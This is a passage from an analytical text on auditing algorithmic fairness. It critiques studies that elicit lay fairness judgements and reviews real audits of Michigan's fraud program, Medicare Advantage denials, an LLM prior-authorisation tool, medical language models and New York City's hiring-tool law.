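In 2022, Telukunta and Nadendla developed the yes-or-no procedure into what they call the latent assessment model ("latent" means hidden). No auditor can review every file that a system might process, so they wanted a program to learn from a sample of her answers and predict the rest. She doesn't have to apply any particular measure of fairness. She compares the system's outcome g(x) with her own view f(x), and her answer s is

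s = 1 ("unfair") if d(g(x), f(x)) ≥ ε, and s = 0 ("fair") otherwise

The model takes her way of measuring distance, d, as known. The program has to infer her judgements f and her tolerance ε.

Inferring the auditor's own decision from her fairness answers is easy for yes-or-no decisions if she tolerates no disagreement. When the bank refuses someone and she answers "unfair", she would have approved the loan. Scores are harder. Suppose we could show her one file with every possible score from 1 to 10, and she accepted 3 to 7 and rejected the rest. We could work out that her own score was 5 and that her tolerance ε was more than 2 and at most 3. In a real audit, though, each file has only one score, so the program has to combine her answers about different people and assume that she judged them all by the same rule.

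The model also assumes that the system's score doesn't influence her own. Telukunta and Nadendla list anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a figure one has just seen, among the biases that f captures. But f depends only on the file. If an auditor would have chosen 5 but chooses 7 because she has seen the system's 8, the system has helped to set its own reference outcome. Asking for her judgement before she sees the score would avoid this.

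The paper includes a theorem about how many answers the program needs. The program must learn the auditor's rule, learn the system's rule, and check that the two learned rules are close. An auditor can be 95% sure of the conclusion if the three steps' chances of failure add up to no more than 5%. The published condition allows a total of almost 205%, so three steps that each failed 60% of the time would meet it. The theorem therefore gives an auditor no useful guide to sample size.

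Telukunta and Nadendla reused data that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had collected from 400 online crowd workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants from the COMPAS data and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Nobody asked the workers whether COMPAS had treated these defendants fairly. Telukunta and Nadendla instead took each prediction as the worker's hidden judgement, so their experiment did not test the distinctive part of their model, which recovers that judgement from verdicts of "fair" and "unfair".

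They then trained three standard kinds of program to predict each worker's answers. The best, logistic regression, was more than 80% accurate for 249 of the 400 workers. However, if a worker answered "no" for 40 of the 50 defendants, a program could reach 80% by always guessing "no".

Telukunta and Nadendla sorted similar defendants into clusters. Most workers gave matching answers within 80% to 90% of the clusters, but none did so in all of them. Among the 249 more predictable workers, 27.5% satisfied predictive parity between men and women, and 9.5% did so between racial groups. Most satisfied none of the three group fairness measures tested.

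The paper overstates these results by describing them as the workers' preferences among measures. If 25 of a worker's 50 defendants were Black, changing her answer for one of them would move her rate for Black defendants by four percentage points, so she could easily pass or fail a measure by chance.

### Asking the public about kidneys

Telukunta and Nadendla next turned to kidney placement, which means offering a dead donor's kidney to patients on a waiting list. Patients and their families usually lack the medical knowledge to say whether a surgeon should accept a particular kidney, so *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) suggests asking them only whether they agree with the decision. No patients took part in this study, which used the same crowd workers' predictions about defendants.

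Knowing whether a person agrees with each of a tool's decisions is enough to calculate some error-rate comparisons. If she agrees with 90% of its approvals of men and 70% of its approvals of women, the tool fails predictive parity by 20 percentage points, measured against her judgement. Equal opportunity is harder to calculate when there are more than two possible outcomes, because her disagreement doesn't show which outcome she would have chosen.

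Suppose a tool gives a score of 8 to 20% of a group, and a reviewer agrees with three-quarters of those scores, or 15% of the group. She might think all, some or none of the other 80% should also have got an 8. So among the people she thinks should get an 8, the share who got one could be anything from 16% (15/95) to 100%.

The paper calculates the lower limit this way, but her other answers can narrow the range. She can't have wanted an 8 for someone if she agreed with their score of 5. If she agreed with three-quarters of the other scores too, only 20% of the group would remain in doubt, and the lower limit would rise to 15/35, or 43%.

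#### The 2024 survey

In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), Telukunta, Rao and colleagues showed members of the public real kidney decisions and asked them to assess software that predicts how likely a surgeon is to accept a given kidney for a given patient. They recruited 85 participants in December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed the answers of 75.

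Each participant saw ten donors, with ten potential recipients for each. The survey gave every recipient's age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the hospital, along with the software's prediction and the surgeon's decision. Participants rated the software's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

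The survey didn't ask which patient should have received the kidney or which measure of fairness participants preferred. The researchers estimated the preferences by assuming that people combine the gaps between groups on six measures:

combined gap = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆

Each φ is the gap on one measure, and each β is the weight people give it. The weights add up to 1. A combined gap near zero should lead to a rating near 7, and a large one to a rating near 1. The researchers then searched for the single set of weights that best reproduced everyone's ratings:

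| Measure compared between groups | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| False positive rate | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Approval rate (statistical parity) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about equal accuracy and considers the software reasonably fair. But their method can only detect comparative preferences. If a participant gave a low rating because she thought a particular patient deserved the kidney, the model would still attribute her rating to gaps between groups.

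The near-zero weight on equal opportunity is also poor evidence that people don't care about it. The researchers calculated each gap within a set of ten patients, of whom only one or two received a kidney. Equal opportunity compares groups among recipients. If the only recipient in a set was a woman, there were no men to compare her with.

#### The 2025 study

In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) apparently used the same participants to study a tool that American surgeons now consult. The tool comes from the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs organ matching in the United States. It predicts how long a patient would wait for another good kidney and how likely the patient is to die before getting one.

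The researchers estimated weights for three comparisons. Independence compares the groups' predictions overall, separation compares predictions among patients about whom surgeons made the same decision, and sufficiency compares surgeons' decisions among patients with the same predictions. For race, the weights were 0.14, 0.44 and 0.42. The paper reports a strong preference for separation and sufficiency, but the weights for age (0.27, 0.39 and 0.34) and gender (0.29, 0.31 and 0.40) are not far from a third each. When the researchers simulated a public whose preferences were split evenly between the three, their method gave different answers from run to run.

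They also report that the public finds the tool completely fair by gender and race (a score of 7) and completely unfair by age (a score of 1). These scores are the model's estimates, not averages of participants' answers. As printed, the model rescales the three gaps in each set of patients so that the largest becomes 0 and the smallest becomes 1, then treats totals near 0 as fair. This discards the size of the gaps and reverses their order, so the scores need checking against the raw ratings.

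Telukunta and colleagues respond to the verdict on age by arguing that doctors have good medical reasons to treat older and younger patients differently. They advise the network to explain those reasons to the public. This advice may be sound, but it treats medical opinion as the reference outcome and the survey as a measure of public trust. The sample was also weak for this question, since 6% of participants were over 60, compared with 22% in the census figures the paper cites.

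### Surgeons' decisions as a substitute

The kidney studies couldn't use patients' eventual health as a reference, because following patients after surgery takes two to five years. Telukunta and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for using surgeons' decisions instead, which may be biased and leave out everyone else's opinion. However, they also use surgeons' decisions to calculate most of their own measures.

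In one example from the 2024 survey, a 24-year-old man who lived ten miles from the hospital and had an excellent survival score didn't receive the kidney, which went to a 43-year-old woman 209 miles away. A donor's kidneys can go to at most two patients, so "no transplant" doesn't mean that a surgeon considered the man unsuitable, but the calculation still treats it as the correct answer for him. The software gave nine of the ten patients in this set at least a 50% chance of acceptance, and eight of those nine predictions count as errors.

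According to Telukunta and Nadendla's 2023 paper, transplant centres sometimes reject a kidney because others have already rejected it repeatedly, and many surgeons are too optimistic about how soon a better one will arrive. Software that copied these habits perfectly would pass every error-rate comparison against surgeons' decisions.

Surgeons' decisions are a reasonable reference for the narrower question of whether the software predicts what surgeons will do. To learn whether a surgeon *should* have accepted a kidney, an auditor could ask other surgeons to judge the file without seeing the decision or the software's prediction. Telukunta and colleagues plan something similar for the network's tool, in which surgeons will estimate patients' risk of death themselves.

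### Lay auditors in 2026

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people without AI training much more say in how to judge a system. They met 30 participants individually for nearly two hours each and showed them software that classified people in the German credit data as good or bad risks. Participants chose which characteristics the software should be fair about, picked or invented a measure for each, and set the largest gap they would accept.

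Luo and colleagues analysed 26 of these sessions. Twenty-one participants chose gender, one of the two most popular characteristics, but 15 chose whether an applicant had a registered telephone. Sixteen explained that a characteristic they had picked had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Twelve objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels, and eight didn't want the software to prejudge people's choices, such as what they wanted the money for.

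Participants agreed much less about how to measure fairness. They made 128 pairings of a characteristic with a measure:

- In 31, they chose counterfactual fairness, which requires an applicant's result to stay the same if only that characteristic changes.
- In 28, they designed their own measure, usually by combining existing ones.
- In 20, they chose equal opportunity.

Participants chose at least five different measures for each of the six most popular characteristics, and 20 participants used different measures for different characteristics. Ten changed their priorities during the session. Participants differed less in how strict they were. They mostly accepted gaps of less than 6%, whereas experts commonly allow 10% or 20%.

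Nobody in this study chose statistical parity, although it received a weight of up to 0.28 in the 2024 kidney survey. Equal opportunity was fairly popular in this study but had almost no weight in the kidney survey. The two studies differed in both subjects and methods, so it would be risky to treat either result as what the public wants.

Nearly all of the chosen measures are comparisons, if we include comparing an applicant with a hypothetical version of herself. This is partly because Luo and colleagues excluded four participants who wanted the software to judge applicants by whether they could afford the loan. The researchers saw this as a view about how to train the software, not about whether its outcomes were fair. But the principle that an applicant who can repay should get the loan is also a standard for outcomes, and a non-comparative one.

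In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to audit descriptions of 13 government systems, including ones for allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. Each person assessed up to three systems, one at a time. They rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups it might harm, and chose which group the developers should protect first.

On a five-point scale, participants gave immigration fraud detection an average risk rating of 4.33 and renewable energy software 3.20. But 37% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, some of whom saw more risk across systems. Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply consistent values. It also means that a system's rating depends considerably on who rates it.

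The researchers checked the ratings against their own scores for how severe each system's harms could be. An extra point of severity raised participants' ratings by only 0.14 points, so going from the bottom to the top of the five-point scale would add about half a point. On average, participants named 52% of the groups the researchers expected. Both checks use the researchers' judgement as the benchmark, which again needs vetting. A participant who mentioned veterans when the researchers hadn't may have been guessing, or may have noticed something the researchers missed.

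Participants largely agreed on principles. For example, 79% thought systems should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities, and 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being. Yet about half agreed that algorithms should stick to their main goals and disregard people's needs and welfare, so at least 39% must have agreed with both statements about needs. Support for a general principle is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about a particular case. The instructions may also have influenced participants' answers, since they included sample answers from a fictional social worker who was concerned about housing and jobs.

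The studies asked people for quite different kinds of judgement:

| Subject | Participants analysed | What they judged | Singly or by comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 400 | Whether each defendant would reoffend | Each person singly |
| Kidneys | 75 in the 2024 study | Whether software was fair to groups of patients | By comparison |
| Credit | 26 | Which measures to use and what gaps to accept | Mostly by comparison |
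| Government systems | 110 | How risky each system's mistakes would be, and for whom | Each system singly, with no individual cases |

### When auditors disagree

None of these studies measured how far people agree on what outcome each person should receive. The data from crowd workers come closest, but those workers were predicting crimes. The 1974 sentencing experiment is better evidence. In it, fifty federal judges disagreed widely about what sentence the same offender should get.

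Whether such disagreement rules out a single reference outcome depends on its cause. If auditors differ because they are tired or overlook details, averaging a panel's scores can help because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose individual scores typically differ by two points from the average that all such auditors would give. The average score of nine independent auditors would typically differ by only two-thirds of a point (2 ÷ √9), although any bias that all nine share would remain.

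Averaging is much less useful when people disagree about values. If half of a panel think that a patient's age should affect her chance of getting a kidney and half think it shouldn't, the average is a compromise that may satisfy nobody. Luo and colleagues suggest using the most popular choices as one way to settle differences between stakeholders, but they warn that this may not protect people from biases that are widespread in society. Negotiation could produce a more considered answer, but it is hard to organise for many people and may end in deadlock.

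An auditor can instead accept a range of outcomes. Suppose five people give a defendant risk scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and a system gives a 9. The people disagree about the right score, but all five scores are well below the system's. The auditor can treat the 9 as a mistake without deciding which of the five people is right.

When reviewers disagree about a yes-or-no decision, an auditor can classify the case as undecided. Suppose three reviewers independently read the files of 100 people whom a bank refused. All three would have approved 12 of them, all three would have refused 60, and they split over the other 28. The auditor can report 12 refusals that every reviewer thought wrong and 40 that at least one reviewer thought wrong. A majority vote would produce a single number, but it would treat a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict.

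A range is safer than a falsely precise answer, but it can hide unequal treatment, as a legal range of sentences or payments can. An auditor who accepts a range also has to compare how the system treats people whose outcomes fall within it.

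## What audits of working systems have found

In the invented housing-benefit example, the right answer was known for every applicant. Auditors of real systems have either obtained the right answers themselves, by reopening old cases or asking clinicians, or compared groups without them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. Many findings involved no staff, so the program often did more than support decisions. After Congressman Sander Levin and others criticised the program, the agency reopened its cases. Staff checked whether each person had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud.

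Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for people who had been penalised and hadn't appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff reversed about 44,000 findings in total, or 70%, and the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A figure of 93% also circulates, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it when the agency had checked only some of the cases. The later figure of 85% is therefore the better estimate for findings the computer made alone.

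One cause was the agency's practice of spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Her employer reports $6,500 in wages for the quarter, which averages $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden earnings while claiming. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. All the cases in that batch had involved staff as well as the computer.

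A reversal doesn't always mean the person did nothing wrong. Staff reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. The agency says that in most reversals overall, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The auditors would have found the program right far more often if they had used overpayment as the reference outcome. But the accusations were of fraud, and the agency needed evidence of fraud to penalise these people.

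The 85% is also a share of accusations, which corresponds to a predictive value of 15%. It doesn't measure what share of honest claimants the program accused, or how much fraud it missed. When an investigator was involved, 44% of findings still failed. We can't credit the investigators with the whole difference between the two rates, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random.

Comparing outcomes between groups could easily have missed the averaging fault. The formula treated everyone with the same quarterly wages alike, so a comparison of men with women would have shown a disparity only if irregular work was more common in one group. The agency's announcements don't break the errors down by race or sex, so they don't show whether some groups suffered more.

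### Medicare refusals checked against the coverage rules

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage for a fixed payment per member, which gives them a reason to refuse expensive care. They often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Insurers must cover whatever ordinary Medicare covers, so an auditor can use Medicare's written rules as a reference.

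For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) took a random sample of the authorisation requests that 15 large insurers had refused in the first week of June 2019, and analysed 247 of them. Experts in Medicare's rules read each file and passed it to a doctor if the case depended on medical need. If the doctor thought the treatment unnecessary, the office normally accepted the refusal. If the doctor thought it necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the office would fault the insurer. This procedure makes the office more likely to have missed a wrong refusal than to have faulted a correct one.

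The office estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. That comes to 1,631 requests in one week. If the other weeks of 2019 were similar, the 15 insurers refused about 85,000 such requests that year.

Many of these refusals followed from the insurers' stricter criteria. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years, and the insurer allowed only one such device in that time. Medicare's rule for walkers has no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. An auditor using the insurer's criteria would have called the refusal correct.

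The 13.3% is good evidence about what ordinary Medicare would have covered, but weaker evidence of how often insurers broke the rules. Under Medicare's manual, insurers' criteria may be "no more restrictive" than Medicare's own, but officials told the inspector general that insurers may add evidence-based criteria that don't contradict Medicare's rules.

The insurers' trade association objected that the review gave a misleading impression, pointing out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That approval rate is compatible with the review's finding that 13.3% of refusals were wrong. If both rates held, about seven in every 1,000 requests would be wrongly refused, or about 200,000 requests in 2018, when insurers refused 1.5 million. The inspector general sampled only refusals,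 so neither rate shows how many approvals were mistaken.

Insurers' staff and computer systems both contributed to the decisions, so the review wasn't a test of one piece of software. But it did find software faults in a second sample, which consisted of refused payments for care that patients had already received. One insurer's system had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, and the insurer said that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests. A programming error can affect more cases than a typical clerical mistake because it can recur until somebody notices it.

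#### The 2026 follow-up

The inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026, but with a different design. The office compared how often 19 insurers had refused care after a hospital stay in June 2024, and how often they gave way when patients appealed. The health policy organisation KFF collects the main figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026):

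| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The appeals suggest that auditors should look hard at nursing facilities as well as long-term care hospitals, which had the highest refusal rates. Insurers refused far fewer requests at nursing facilities but could defend hardly any of the refusals that patients challenged.

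Comparing insurers gives auditors further leads. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers and their contractors also refused 40% of these requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everybody else. For long-term care hospitals, Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* reports that Aetna refused 80% of requests, while the 16 insurers outside the largest three refused 42% on average. These gaps warrant investigation, but they don't show which insurer is right, because one with a low refusal rate may be approving unnecessary stays or receiving stronger requests.

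Successful appeals are an imperfect substitute for checking the files. Out of every 100 refusals for nursing facilities, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. Even if every appeal reached the correct result, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 99%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share may be well below the 95% success rate of appeals. KFF adds that an insurer may grant an appeal to keep the case from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would harm the insurer's quality rating. A random sample of files, like the one in 2022, avoids both problems.

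### Anterior's audit of its own tool

Insurers increasingly use software to process prior authorisations. The company Anterior makes a tool that uses language models to read a patient's records and the insurer's guidelines. The tool recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a human reviewer, never refusing it. In March 2026 the company published *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, an audit by three of its own employees (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026).

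They used 7,166 real cases, covered by 27 different guidelines. Registered nurses had reviewed every case, and their decisions served as the reference outcomes:

| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approved | 2,901 | 230 |
| Tool escalated | 203 | 3,832 |

The tool disagreed with the nurses in 433 cases (6.0%). To test for fairness, Selvaraj and colleagues compared this error rate between groups. They decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five percentage points, and checked whether the whole 95% confidence interval fell within that limit.

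| Groups compared | Error rates | Interval for the gap, in points | Chance of detecting a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Almost 100% |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Almost 100% |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 88% |
| Non-white and white patients | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 51% |

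The results for sex and age are convincing on the measure the company chose, but the result for race is not. Only 13% of patients had a usable race or ethnicity on record, and 164 of them were non-white, so the error rate for non-white patients is based on about 11 errors. The test had only an even chance of detecting a real gap of five percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for the guideline and other characteristics, the interval for the gap also extended beyond five points. They rightly call the evidence on race inconclusive.

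#### Why it rejected equal approval rates

Selvaraj and colleagues decided against comparing approval rates because a tool that follows good medical guidelines perfectly may approve more requests from one group than another. Symptoms, risks and recommended treatments vary with age and sex. Requiring equal rates could lead to medically wrong decisions, and equal rates could also hide errors.

This is a good reason not to require equal approval rates to pass an audit. It is a weaker reason to leave approval rates out of the audit, because a gap might lead someone to question a guideline. The nurses and the tool applied the same insurers' guidelines. If one of those guidelines had allowed a patient only one walking aid every five years, both would have declined to approve the 76-year-old's walker, and the audit would have recorded a correct escalation. The Medicare review could find that fault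 because its reference came from outside the insurer.

#### What the test leaves out

Like other error-rate comparisons, the fairness test doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong overall. Anterior publishes the counts behind the 6.0% in an appendix and describes the error rate as low, but it sets no maximum. The five-point limit is also generous for a tool this accurate. With enough cases, error rates of 4% in one group and 8% in another would pass, although the tool would be wrong twice as often for the second group.

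Combining the two kinds of error also hides their different effects on patients. A mistaken approval gives a patient treatment that the guideline doesn't support, while an unnecessary escalation makes the patient wait. The tool escalated 203 of the 3,104 requests that nurses would have approved, or 6.5%. Selvaraj and colleagues don't report this rate separately for women and men, so a reader can't tell whether one group waits more often.

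The nurses' judgments are also an imperfect reference. The nurses reviewed the cases after the tool had made its recommendations, and the paper doesn't report whether they could see those recommendations. If they could, some may have deferred to the tool, which would make 6.0% too low. The paper also doesn't report how often two nurses disagree about the same case, which would help readers judge whether 6.0% is good.

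Anterior has an interest in the result. It supplied the data and the reviewers' decisions and chose the five-point limit. Publishing the method and the counts makes the work easier to criticise, and the authors say that independent audits will be essential. Until someone carries one out, this audit is best read as a company's test of its own product.

### Language models that give medical advice

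Researchers can test a language model more freely than an insurer's tool, because they can write a patient's file and then change one detail. Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They compared the recommendations with doctors' judgements of the same cases and with each model's answer when the file gave no background.

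*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an audit of nine models that varied how the file described the patient while keeping the medical details the same. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the file described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

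The same summary says that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than for other groups. The abstract by Omar and colleagues instead says six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated". This means that the models recommended more assessments for these patients than doctors thought the cases needed, whereas a comparison with other groups would show only that the models treated the groups differently.

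The doctors' judgements matter for the scans as well. If a model recommends more scans for rich patients than for poor ones, it may be recommending unnecessary scans for the rich or failing to recommend necessary ones for the poor. These errors need different remedies, but comparing recommendation rates between the two groups can't distinguish them.

#### The ChatGPT Health test

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 found a very different pattern. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a health information service that OpenAI had launched for the public the month before. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 60 cases in 21 medical specialties, and three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers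 then presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, which produced 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did in 52% of the answers about emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it described early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor unnecessarily.

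epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that neither race nor gender had a significant effect. The summary gives error rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, but these appear to be the shares that the system got right. With only 60 underlying cases, the study could have missed a modest difference between groups. Still, a researcher who tested only for such differences would have reported no significant problem, even though the system misjudged about half of the emergencies.

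Three of the audits described so far combined clinicians' judgements with a comparison between groups, and the two kinds of evidence didn't always point the same way:

| Audit | Differences between groups | Departures from clinicians' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior's tool | Half a point or less for sex, age and income; unresolved for race | 6.0% of recommendations |
| Nine language models (2025) | Found in all nine | Found, including far too many mental health assessments for some patients |
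| ChatGPT Health (2026) | No significant effect of race or gender | 52% of emergencies judged too mildly |

The last two rows don't show that newer models are less biased. The studies used different cases and asked for different kinds of advice, and the earlier one was much larger and so could detect smaller effects.

Other comparisons in the ChatGPT Health study did reveal faults. The odds that the system would shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the file included someone playing down the patient's symptoms. Its suicide-crisis messages also appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for people who described a specific plan to harm themselves. Finding this second fault required knowing only which people were in greater danger. That ranking is close to Ben-David and colleagues' merit order, with need in place of merit.

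The 52% figure is open to dispute. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the result depended partly on how the questions were asked. They gave an asthma case to several leading models, and three scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose from fixed answers but 100% when they could reply freely. Across 17 cases, five models did 6.4 percentage points better with messages written the way patients write. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

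This criticism affects the two findings differently. If the format made every answer seem too mild, that distortion would inflate the overall error rate but largely cancel out in comparisons between Black and white patients. But a restrictive format could also hide differences between groups by pushing most answers into the same category. Repeating both checks with open-ended replies would help settle the question.

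### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on outcome comparison alone. It covers automated tools that substantially help employers choose candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and Ul Haq and colleagues described it as a current requirement in 2026. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

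The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

She must also do this for combinations of sex and race. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the tool selects half of them:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |
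| White women | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |

The tool selects 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women, so the ratio of selection rates for sex is 1. The ratio for race is also 1. Only the combined categories show that the tool selects white women and Black men less often.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide large differences in scores between groups. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the men above it have near-perfect scores and the women are barely above it. An employer who interviews only the top 5% would then see mostly men.

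The ratio, like any outcome comparison, does not measure whether the tool chose people who could do the job, so the CV-screening tools that Webster tested might well score close to 1. The required categories also exclude age and disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting its published ratios.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate who sues under other discrimination laws. The city's rules also allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a pooled ratio may look good even when the tool works badly for one employer's applicants.

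Few employers appear to have published audit results or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some may not have used automated tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't help "substantially" enough to be covered.

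In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. Employers with low ratios have the most reason not to publish them, so the tools with public audits may well have better ratios than the rest.
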